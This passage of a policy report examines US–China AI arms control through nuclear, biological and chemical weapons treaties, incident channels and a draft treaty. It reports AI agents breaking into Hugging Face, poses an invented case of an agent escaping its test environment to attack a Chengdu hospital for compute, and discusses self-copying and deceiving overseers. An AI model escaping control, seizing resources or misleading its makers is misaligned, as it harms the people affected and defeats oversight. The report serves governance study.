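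That difference is the main reason China gives for refusing three-way limits. When the first Trump administration asked it to join talks with Russia, a senior Chinese official replied that China would gladly take part if the Americans first cut their arsenal to its level. Secrecy also matters more to the country with fewer weapons, since an enemy that knew where all of them were could try to destroy them in one strike. An agreement with equal limits and equal inspections would therefore require China to give up more than its rivals.

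American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. Beijing suspended the talks, which might have led to awkward questions about its arsenal, in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later it still agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a promise that nobody could check.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that two things have changed since the treaty took effect in 2011: China has expanded its nuclear forces, which Washington had not foreseen, and Russia has attacked Ukraine. Trump wants a replacement that includes China. China rebuffed calls to slow its build-up when he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen,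 according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Making history’: Trump, Putin and Xi meet in unprecedented China summit*.

China is behind in AI too, and its nuclear record suggests that it would refuse any deal that froze each country's share of compute. A capability threshold might suit China better, because American companies would usually reach the threshold first. But Beijing might still see a threshold as a trap if China had to open its laboratories to inspectors.

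### How closely does AI resemble the bomb?

Writers on AI have drawn many different lessons from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, finds that they turn to norms, confidence-building measures and communities of experts where formal verification looks unworkable. Which lessons apply to AI depends on how similar it is to nuclear technology.

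AI development is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test and satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a satellite cannot show what a data centre is computing. Every missile made at Votkinsk had to leave through a gate where inspectors were waiting, whereas a trained model can be sent over a network. Nuclear work was not always visible either, and the first Soviet test in 1949 came sooner than the Americans expected. Monitoring improved because governments worked on it for years. They could do the same for AI, though they would be starting with a more difficult target.

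Private ownership could make AI harder to limit than nuclear weapons, but easier for outsiders to observe. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes and could order them to stop. Companies build most frontier AI, so an American president who promised a limit might first need a law from Congress, and the companies would lobby against it. But private ownership need not keep inspectors out. Soviet inspectors spent years at the gate of a missile plant in Magna, Utah, that belonged to a private contractor. Companies also sell their products to the public and employ people who can resign and talk to journalists, so outsiders can learn more about them than about a secret weapons laboratory.

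AI's civilian value makes it harder to restrict. In 1946 experts could propose putting every dangerous nuclear activity under a UN authority partly because hardly any industry yet depended on those activities. Businesses and hospitals already use AI, so a broad ban would be very expensive. But civilian value also gives negotiators something to offer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with nuclear power to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could offer chips or access to models. The United States would have far more to offer than China.

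The speed of change also makes AI harder to control. SALT took two and a half years to negotiate, and the partial test ban took eight. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, the computing power needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 15 during negotiations as long as SALT's. A limit based on the best model at the start of such talks would be badly out of date before anyone signed it. An AI agreement would therefore need officials with the authority to change its numerical limits without negotiating a new treaty each time, and this would require a lot of trust between the two rivals.

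The last difference is that AI can escape its owner's control. A stolen warhead cannot copy itself or decide where to go. A thief who steals a model can make as many copies as there are computers to run them, and at Hugging Face a group of agents went somewhere their operators had never sent them. Deterrence works by threatening a government that controls its weapons, so it does not help against AI that the government no longer controls.

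The technical problem is therefore harder than anything the Cold War negotiators faced, but the politics may be easier. Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many missiles each should have, but neither wanted a Soviet officer to launch one without orders, so Kennedy's officials told the Soviets about the locks less than three months after the Cuban missile crisis. Similarly, neither Washington nor Beijing gains from an AI system that no one controls.

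## What does the ban on biological weapons show?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons without any inspections, whereas American and Soviet negotiators usually left a nuclear limit out of a treaty if they could not check it. The convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, according to Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026), and 189 countries are bound by it, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Governments can't yet check most limits on AI either, so the convention is useful evidence of how well states keep a promise that no one checks. The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale, but most members seem to have kept it.

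### How the ban came about

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Three months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stockpile and kept only defensive research.

Officials said the United States was giving up biological weapons because they were unpredictable. But the programme had not failed technically. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon ended it just as 25 years of work had paid off. His advisers also reasoned that the United States already had nuclear weapons, so a cheap way to kill on the same scale would mostly help poorer enemies.

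Britain had proposed a treaty the year before. Until then diplomats had usually treated chemical and biological weapons together, as in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of both in war. British ministers thought they would make more progress by separating the two, according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament.

The British draft of July 1969 did not provide for inspections of laboratories or factories. In Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, the minister George Thomson explains that such inspections would have to be "so intrusive as to be politically unacceptable to many states" and still could not rule out secret production. Britain did want the UN Secretary-General to investigate automatically if a country complained of a biological attack.

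Moscow insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons until 30 March 1971, when it submitted its own draft of a separate biological ban. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* told Henry Kissinger that the Soviet Union apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol in return, which the United States did in 1975. The final text was based on the Soviet draft and left out the automatic investigation. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. China joined in 1984.

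### Why purpose marks the line

The convention forbids members to develop, make or keep biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes, along with equipment for delivering them as weapons. The negotiators chose this wording because a company that makes an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax, and may use the same kind of tanks as a weapons maker. The convention has no list of banned germs, so it also covers pathogens that did not exist in 1972, including any that someone designs with AI.

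The drawback is that finding anthrax in a laboratory proves very little. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from equipment anyone could buy, and had worked on a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Washington said it needed both to test its defences, but a Russian official would have had to take that on trust.

AI companies have also had difficulty judging intent. In September 2026 Anthropic reported its first documented cases of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. According to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, the company tried to judge intent from factors such as which pathogens were involved, how credible the user's institution was and whether users had hidden who or where they were. In one case its model, Claude, gave a user information partly because the research was about making a pathogen weaker. Any ban on using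 AI to make biological weapons would face this problem, since a request rarely proves what the help is for.

### The Soviet violation

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the treaty's official guardians. In 1973, a year after signing it, Soviet leaders began expanding their old germ-weapons programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to work on vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people eventually took part in the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

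On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to Alibek, workers had restarted the machinery without replacing an exhaust filter. At least 66 people died. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records.

Reports of the outbreak reached the West within months, and the US government publicly asked for an explanation in March 1980. The Soviet government again blamed contaminated meat. American satellites could photograph the compound but not what was growing inside it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation believable. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American cities to present that explanation.

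Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute within the programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described weapons work that Western intelligence had largely missed. The American and British governments complained to Moscow the following spring but kept the matter quiet to protect their relations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, banned the work. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of documents, lists a Russian newspaper's report on the decree, headlined "This Means Work Was Under Way". Yeltsin conceded the next month that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and animals had died in villages further along the same line.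 Tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden from the KGB showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

Moscow admitted what it had done only 13 years after the accident and 20 years after the treaty was signed. From 1987, the Soviet Union had also filed the yearly declarations on biological research that treaty members had agreed to exchange, but it left out the weapons.

South Africa cheated too, with far fewer people. It ratified the convention in 1975, and its apartheid government later ran a secret biological and chemical weapons programme called Project Coast. Daily Maverick reports that it had about 20 scientists and 145 employees at its height, but these figures are estimates because the programme's records are missing or destroyed.

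### Failed visits and a rejected protocol

American and British experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw chambers for testing how germs spread through air, and their hosts denied that these had anything to do with weapons. In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on a series of visits, first to civilian sites and then to military ones.

The visits had to be mutual, so Russian teams went to American and British sites, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer, and claimed to find signs of weapons work there. Because the ban depends on the purpose of the work, neither side could prove the other wrong. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits petered out in the mid-1990s. The US State Department still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

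Other members tried to write inspections into the convention itself. In 1994 they set up a group with a mandate to consider "possible verification measures" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). By 2001 the group had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, a new organisation would visit some of them, and members could demand an investigation of a suspected violation.

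The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Fear of exposing secrets has also limited inspections elsewhere. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. Several American allies had supported the protocol as an imperfect deterrent, because a cheat would have needed a cover story that could convince visiting inspectors.

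Iraq's record gives each side some support. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid its past biological weapons programme from inspectors for four years. Inspectors forced it to admit the programme in 1995, after noticing that it had imported about 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria and could not account for 17 tonnes. This shows that determined inspectors can find a hidden programme. But these inspectors had powers that only a defeated country would accept and that no one could impose on the United States or China.

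### What the chemical weapons treaty has

The Chemical Weapons Convention came two decades later and has what the biological treaty lacks.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 |
| Took effect | 1975 | 1997 |
| Permanent staff | A support unit of a few officials | About 500, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
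| Routine inspections | None | At declared military and industrial sites |
| Who investigates alleged use | The UN Secretary-General | The OPCW |

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological weapons, partly because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making it takes particular ingredients that inspectors can list and count. Bacteria multiply, so a small sample can become a dangerous stock within days, and the people growing it can destroy the evidence almost as quickly.

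Politics mattered too. American chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules, while drug companies mostly resisted the biological protocol. By the time the chemical negotiators finished in 1992, inspectors had spent four years checking the destruction of American and Soviet missiles.

Military value probably mattered at least as much. Pearson writes in *Two Decades of Strengthening CBW Prohibitions* that both superpowers had chemical weapons in the early 1980s, and that Western defence planners worried mainly about these. Neither superpower would give up a weapon it took seriously without checking that the other had done the same. Many governments expected biological weapons to be less useful, so they accepted a ban without such checks.

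Inspectors confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they declared, about 72,000 tonnes in all. But inspections did not stop Syria's government from using chemical weapons after the country joined in 2013. In August 2026, after that government had fallen, Syria destroyed 42 more munitions left over from its programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

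Britain also accuses Russia of poisoning people with nerve agents and of using riot-control chemicals against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies. In November 2026, Britain asked other members to let the OPCW identify those responsible for the chemical attacks in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Inspectors can provide evidence, but other governments still have to decide whether to confront a great power with it.

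### A last attempt in 2026

In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and is due to meet for the last time on 7–11 December 2026.

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because any delegation can reopen the agreed parts until all of them adopt the whole text. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the conference that set up the group, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

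If adopted, the draft would create a scientific advisory body, a system for helping members with peaceful biology and another group to discuss verification, but it would not provide for inspectors. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Washington has questioned whether any checks should be legally binding, while Russia and Iran have objected to the draft.

The United States and China disagree about one sentence in the report, which acknowledges the Tianjin guidelines, a scientists' biosecurity code named after a Chinese city. China wants to keep the reference and the United States wants to delete it. A larger dispute is over exports. Countries that buy biological equipment want to be able to challenge refusals to sell it, while exporters want the final say, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes. Any AI treaty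 that included China would probably face the same dispute over chips.

States also dispute the existing means of investigation. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of biological weapons work in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries called for a review of the UN's rules for investigating alleged use, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).

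### Is frontier AI like a biological weapon?

The convention shows that a ban can last for half a century without inspections, but it is harder to say how much the ban itself achieved. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, gives it a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, puts more weight on the weapons themselves, which he calls easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, so he goes too far in suggesting that hardly anyone has used them, but Japanese troops reportedly fell ill from their own germs, which supports his main point. If Lewis is right, a ban without inspections would work much less well for something governments badly wanted.

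The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons. It signed the treaty banning them, built them anyway and kept the secret for most of two decades. Nixon's decision to disarm first didn't reassure Soviet officials who assumed it was a trick. A similar delay in detection would be far more harmful with AI, because a country that hid a forbidden project for even two years could be several generations of models ahead by the time anyone found out. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection from Biopreparat, a Soviet bioweapons organization, supports the idea of protecting whistleblowers, though he came forward 16 years after the organization was founded.

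Armed forces and companies both want frontier AI as a whole, unlike a weapon that generals are happy to give up. A general limit on AI therefore looks more like a limit on chemical or nuclear weapons, which the great powers accepted only when they could verify compliance. Lewis adds that in conventional arms talks China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Either government could try the same with a capability threshold for AI.

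Some uses of AI resemble biological weapons more closely. Helping a terrorist design a pathogen gives neither government a military advantage, so a joint promise not to help anyone make biological weapons with AI is a plausible early step. A swarm of AI agents that spreads between computers and obeys nobody could also harm whoever released it, as a germ can infect the attacker. Both governments might give up such a swarm without inspections if both believed that nobody could control it, although Soviet commanders stockpiled plague and smallpox despite the same danger.

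## What could the two countries agree on while they remain rivals?

Proposals for the US–China talks range from an afternoon's technical briefing to a treaty that would halt frontier AI development. They get harder to agree on as they require each government to reveal more about its own AI or give up more of it.

Safety talks can be useful even if they produce no agreement. Former American officials argue that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and weak points, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China would also learn from them, and probably has more to learn, because American companies run the most capable systems. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the United States can influence China a great deal just by showing what it has observed and how it is responding. The Center for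 American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes her, suggests opening with a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and taking questions from the Chinese side. The briefing would reveal little, since OpenAI and METR have already published long accounts of the break-in.

Such a meeting could easily turn into an argument about chips. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) therefore propose keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. They want the two sides to compare technical practices without negotiating anything, and technical experts to attend alongside senior officials.

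### An incident channel, tried on an invented case

The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but have not published a design. The most detailed proposal is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Their channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts. It would cover accidents, theft and misuse by third parties, and leave attacks by a government to other channels.

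Suppose an American company is training an agent to find weaknesses in software. One night the agent gets out of its test environment and, while looking for more computing power, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. By morning the hospital has lost access to its patient records and is turning ambulances away, and nobody in the US government knows about it.

The company has to notice the incident and report it. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control, and New York's RAISE Act requires reports within about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. But these reports go to state or local authorities, and the federal government would be talking to Beijing. It would need its own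 reporting rule or an arrangement for the states to forward reports, even overnight.

China does not need to wait for the company. The hospital could tell Chinese regulators, who could send Washington the addresses the attack was coming from and ask whether any American laboratory recognised them. Asking such questions might be the most valuable use of the channel. In July, promptly asking every large developer might have helped OpenAI discover sooner that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

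The threshold the governments adopt determines whether the case qualifies for an alert. Paul Triolo's likely trigger, unauthorised access by an agent, would be met as soon as the agent entered the hospital's network. Kyle Chan's trigger, serious physical or economic harm, would be met a few hours later, when the hospital stopped functioning. Elmgren and Koh require a danger to life or property that calls for an "urgent large-scale response", and one hospital might not meet that test. A low threshold brings earlier warnings but many more of them, and each one reveals something to a rival about an American or Chinese laboratory.

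Next, someone has to write the message. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and that China's foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator, because diplomats can get a message through but cannot judge what an agent is doing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this pairing as hard in both systems, because the people with authority are often not the people who know how to test models.

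A useful first message could be short. The Chinese engineers would need to know when the agent got out, how to recognise its traffic, whether the company had shut it down and whether copies might still be running. They would not need the model's weights or details of the failed safeguard. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has called for companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Those would help investigators most, but a rival could also learn from them how the agent worked, so governments would probably share only extracts.

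Finally, officials would have to decide whether to wake the presidents. Melanie Sisson's rule is that anything touching nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly, which leaves some room for judgement about a hospital. Technical staff could probably handle the rest if the company showed within an hour that it had stopped the agent, but they could not if the attack spread to a power grid.

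Beijing might not believe the American alert, because an attacker could disguise an operation as an accident, and nobody can tell the two apart in the first hour. But an honest alert contains information that helps the victim stop the damage, which an attacker would rather withhold. If the traffic stopped when the Americans said it would, Beijing would have some evidence of good faith, though a clever attacker could stage that too.

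### Levels instead of red lines

A single threshold works badly for an incident that gets worse overnight. Liu Chong proposes that the two countries instead adjust their response as the risk changes, because, he argues, AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and unsafe. Liu heads a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is linked to China's Ministry of State Security. 최's Korean account of the proposal, *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, lists what Liu thinks the two countries must first define together: how much autonomy is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training.

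An invented scale shows how the idea could work in the hospital case.

| Level | What has happened | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent leaves its test environment but enters no outside system | Mention it at the next regular meeting |
| 2 | It enters computers in the other country | Technical staff send a notice within a day |
| 3 | It endangers lives or an essential service | Technical staff call at once and stay in contact |
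| 4 | It reaches a nuclear or military system | Both leaders hear immediately |

The Chengdu incident would pass through the scale's first three levels in one night. A scale's weakness is that each government grades its own incidents and has a reason to grade them low. A fixed trigger is cruder but leaves governments less room to understate an incident.

Liu says that neither country would have to share its core technology or model parameters. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of their best models are closed. Since those companies run the most capable agents, the United States would probably send more alerts than it received anyway. An American critic could fairly object that embarrassing information would flow mostly one way, but the alerts would also protect the United States from being blamed for attacks it had not ordered.

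The two countries have some common vocabulary to start from. McGlynn, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from both countries in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap in a number of areas. This suggests that drafting the definitions would not be the hardest part of an agreement, though similar documents do not guarantee similar decisions in a crisis.

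### Would anyone answer?

American and Chinese officials have often failed to reach each other in a crisis. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001, according to Elmgren and Koh. The two armed forces have a separate telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice. China did not use it during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

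In 1999 and 2001 the caller mainly had something to explain, and Chinese leaders lost little by waiting while they settled on a response. But ignoring an AI alert would hurt China if it contained what a hospital's engineers needed to restore their systems. That is a reason to hope Chinese leaders would respond promptly in peacetime, though during a confrontation over Taiwan the same message might look like a trick.

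Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because they think a dispute would disrupt those less than military ones. Staff would use it regularly for routine exchanges. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add a standing body to agree on definitions, set procedures and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the two countries' military maritime talks, which discuss encounters between ships and aircraft. Those talks have a mixed record, and China cancelled them over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until April 2024.

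New American chip restrictions, like a visit to Taiwan, could lead Beijing to close a channel between the two governments. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* say Beijing is prepared to respond in kind to further restrictions. A channel that was easy to set up would also be easy to close, so its survival depends on both governments finding it useful before their next quarrel.

### Safety research between rivals

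Researchers in the two countries could also work together on making AI safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds lower risks in two areas: methods for verifying agreements, and shared protocols, meaning common procedures for doing safety work.

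Verification is unusual in that rivals produce better tools by developing them together. If American engineers designed a monitoring device alone, their Chinese counterparts would suspect a back door. The two countries could also safely share protocols. A procedure for isolating an agent that has begun to misbehave, for example, can help every laboratory without revealing how any of them trains its models.

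The main objection to sharing safety research is that much of it also makes AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make systems do what people intended. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of the method to help turn a text-prediction program into ChatGPT. An American who had shared the early work with Chinese colleagues to improve safety would also have helped them build a better product.

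The Center for American Progress argues that techniques for aligning and controlling AI give no country a lasting advantage, and that keeping the best technique secret makes it more likely that someone else will build a system nobody can control. It wants both governments to commit to publishing this research, and thinks it might make sense for American laboratories to publish some of it even if China does not. The history of training AI with human feedback supports part of this argument. The method spread to both countries, so neither gained a permanent lead, but it also sped up the whole field and brought in a great deal of money.

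The objection is therefore strongest for methods that make a model more useful, and weakest for methods of containing it or detecting its escape. The two countries could start with containment and detection. Tests for dangerous abilities are a harder case because the test methods themselves can be sensitive.

Americans would gain from better safeguards on Chinese models, many of which American companies use. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Better refusal training would stop a casual user, but not a skilled one working with open weights.

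### What the scientists have agreed

Track 2 talks have gone further than official ones. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in Britain in October 2023 and brings together senior Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

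- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

In Venice that September, the group called AI safety a global public good and urged governments to prepare together for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, it asked governments to set red lines that they could verify.

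The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of the fourth line. The agents certainly attacked on their own, but whether they crossed the line depends on how much damage counts as "serious", which the scientists did not specify. Liu's preference for adjustable levels is partly a response to such problems. On this point Liu, a Chinese security analyst, disagrees with some of China's most eminent computer scientists.

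A quieter series of talks, between Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, has concentrated on terminology. The two have held 14 sessions on AI and international security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on terms, according to the Tsinghua centre's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander credit these talks with helping to prepare the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. No second meeting followed for over two years, so good preparation did not make up for a lack of political interest. Officials who have to define an "incident" could still start with these glossaries.

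Critics in Washington may see such contacts as benefiting Beijing, since Chinese participants are rarely as independent of their government as American professors are. *Ahead of Beijing*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology whose American researchers discussed loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing in 2026, counters that staying away would leave others to write the rules. Both points can be true. Government ties can also be useful, because a proposal from an institute linked to China's security ministry gives some indication of what Beijing might tolerate, which a fully independent scholar's proposal could not.

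### Narrow bans

The two countries could agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. At the same briefing he asked states to notify one another of AI incidents that affect global security. Xinhua reported that Bengio called for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them under control. None of the three had the authority to commit a government to these proposals.

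The United States and China might easily agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids both countries to develop them by any means. A new promise would therefore matter only if it placed duties on companies. Each government could require developers to test whether a model gives real help to someone making these weapons, to block that help, and to keep the weights private if publishing them would let others remove the safeguards.

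The last duty would fall mainly on China's open-weight developers, and Beijing might suspect that Washington had chosen the rule for that reason. Beijing would have more reason to accept it if the threshold depended only on a model's capabilities and applied equally to American open-weight models. Both countries would gain, since an epidemic started by a terrorist would threaten each of them. A single release could break the agreement if American testers judged a Chinese model dangerous and Chinese testers did not.

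The two countries could build on their 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons by putting it in a signed text. They could also extend it to software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, because an error there could mislead the person who decides. Each country could describe in general terms which steps require human approval while keeping the technical details secret, as American officials did with the locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

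Neither side could check such a promise, and a government that fears a first strike would kill its leaders may want a machine that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this purpose. Bessent insists that competition would not affect the understanding he says Trump and Xi reached on military AI. But in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

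### Pacing the frontier

All of these proposals leave AI companies free to build more capable systems as fast as they can. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter warned of "a real risk that capability development rapidly accelerates" beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

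The letter did not define pacing, so people who wanted a few months of extra testing could sign it alongside people who wanted a long halt. This helped it attract signatures but gave governments no specific proposal to accept or refuse. On 8 September Bessent rejected a pause anyway, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

American diplomats could test that prediction about China by asking. Chinese state television published two conditions for the talks in late summer, according to the Center for American Progress. The two sides must separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington must show that any rules bind its own companies too. The same post raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of AI abilities that could do serious harm.

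Washington could claim to have partly met the second condition, since it has already restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI but exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary framework. The claim would be more convincing if Washington published that framework.

A modest pacing agreement might set a capability threshold and require consultation when any company approached it. Suppose the threshold were a system that could do a year's AI research in a month. An American company would probably reach it first, notify its government and wait while both sides discussed what safeguards to require. That wait would delay the development China has most reason to fear, and in return the United States would gain some assurance that Chinese companies would also wait when they reached the threshold later.

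A supporter of American primacy would see this agreement as a bad trade. The United States would use up its lead at once, while China would make its concession months later, if it kept its word. Companies would also have to reveal how much of their research AI already does, which is among the facts they most want to hide from competitors. A defender can reply that American companies might need the delay for their own safety, and that they would lose less than it seems if Chinese laboratories depend on copying them. The case for the agreement weakens the longer the delay lasts.

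### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely. People could keep using today's AI. The draft has three main limits:

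- nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP;
- nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further;
- anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must register it and accept monitoring.

The first limit is well below the current frontier. DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, activates about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would have banned it.

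The third limit is low enough to make cheating slow. Sixteen chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, then after two years the same 16 chips could match the banned run in about 200 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient or monitoring harder.

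That ban is one of its most contested features. Governments would have to forbid scientists from working on certain ideas, in private companies and probably in universities, and would struggle to catch small teams that continued anyway. Supporters point out that states already restrict research on chemical and biological weapons, though that research has far fewer civilian uses.

Another objection is that a halt would delay medicines and other benefits that better AI might bring, and some people would die sooner without them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand might reject a halt for that reason, while someone who puts it at one in four might accept almost any sacrifice. No measurement can yet show which estimate is closer to the truth, so the treaty appeals mainly to people who already share MIRI's fears.

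China has its own reason to refuse, because a limit that applied equally to both countries would still leave American companies with better existing models and far more chips to run them on. However, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that suggest some interest in coordination. It cites two prominent scientists, neither of whom speaks for the government. Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

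The treaty's drafters concede that the political will for it does not exist. They believed its limits would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if adopted in 2025, but acknowledge that further progress could make them inadequate. If training keeps requiring less compute, governments that wait for a disaster before they sign will need a lower cap on training compute than the draft's, and inspectors who can find clusters of fewer than 16 chips.

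## Should other states be included?

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would start with the United States and China and later include almost every country. The planned incident channel would link only those two. How many members an agreement needs depends on what it requires them to do, and most arguments for wider inclusion support adding particular states for particular tasks.

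### The case for two

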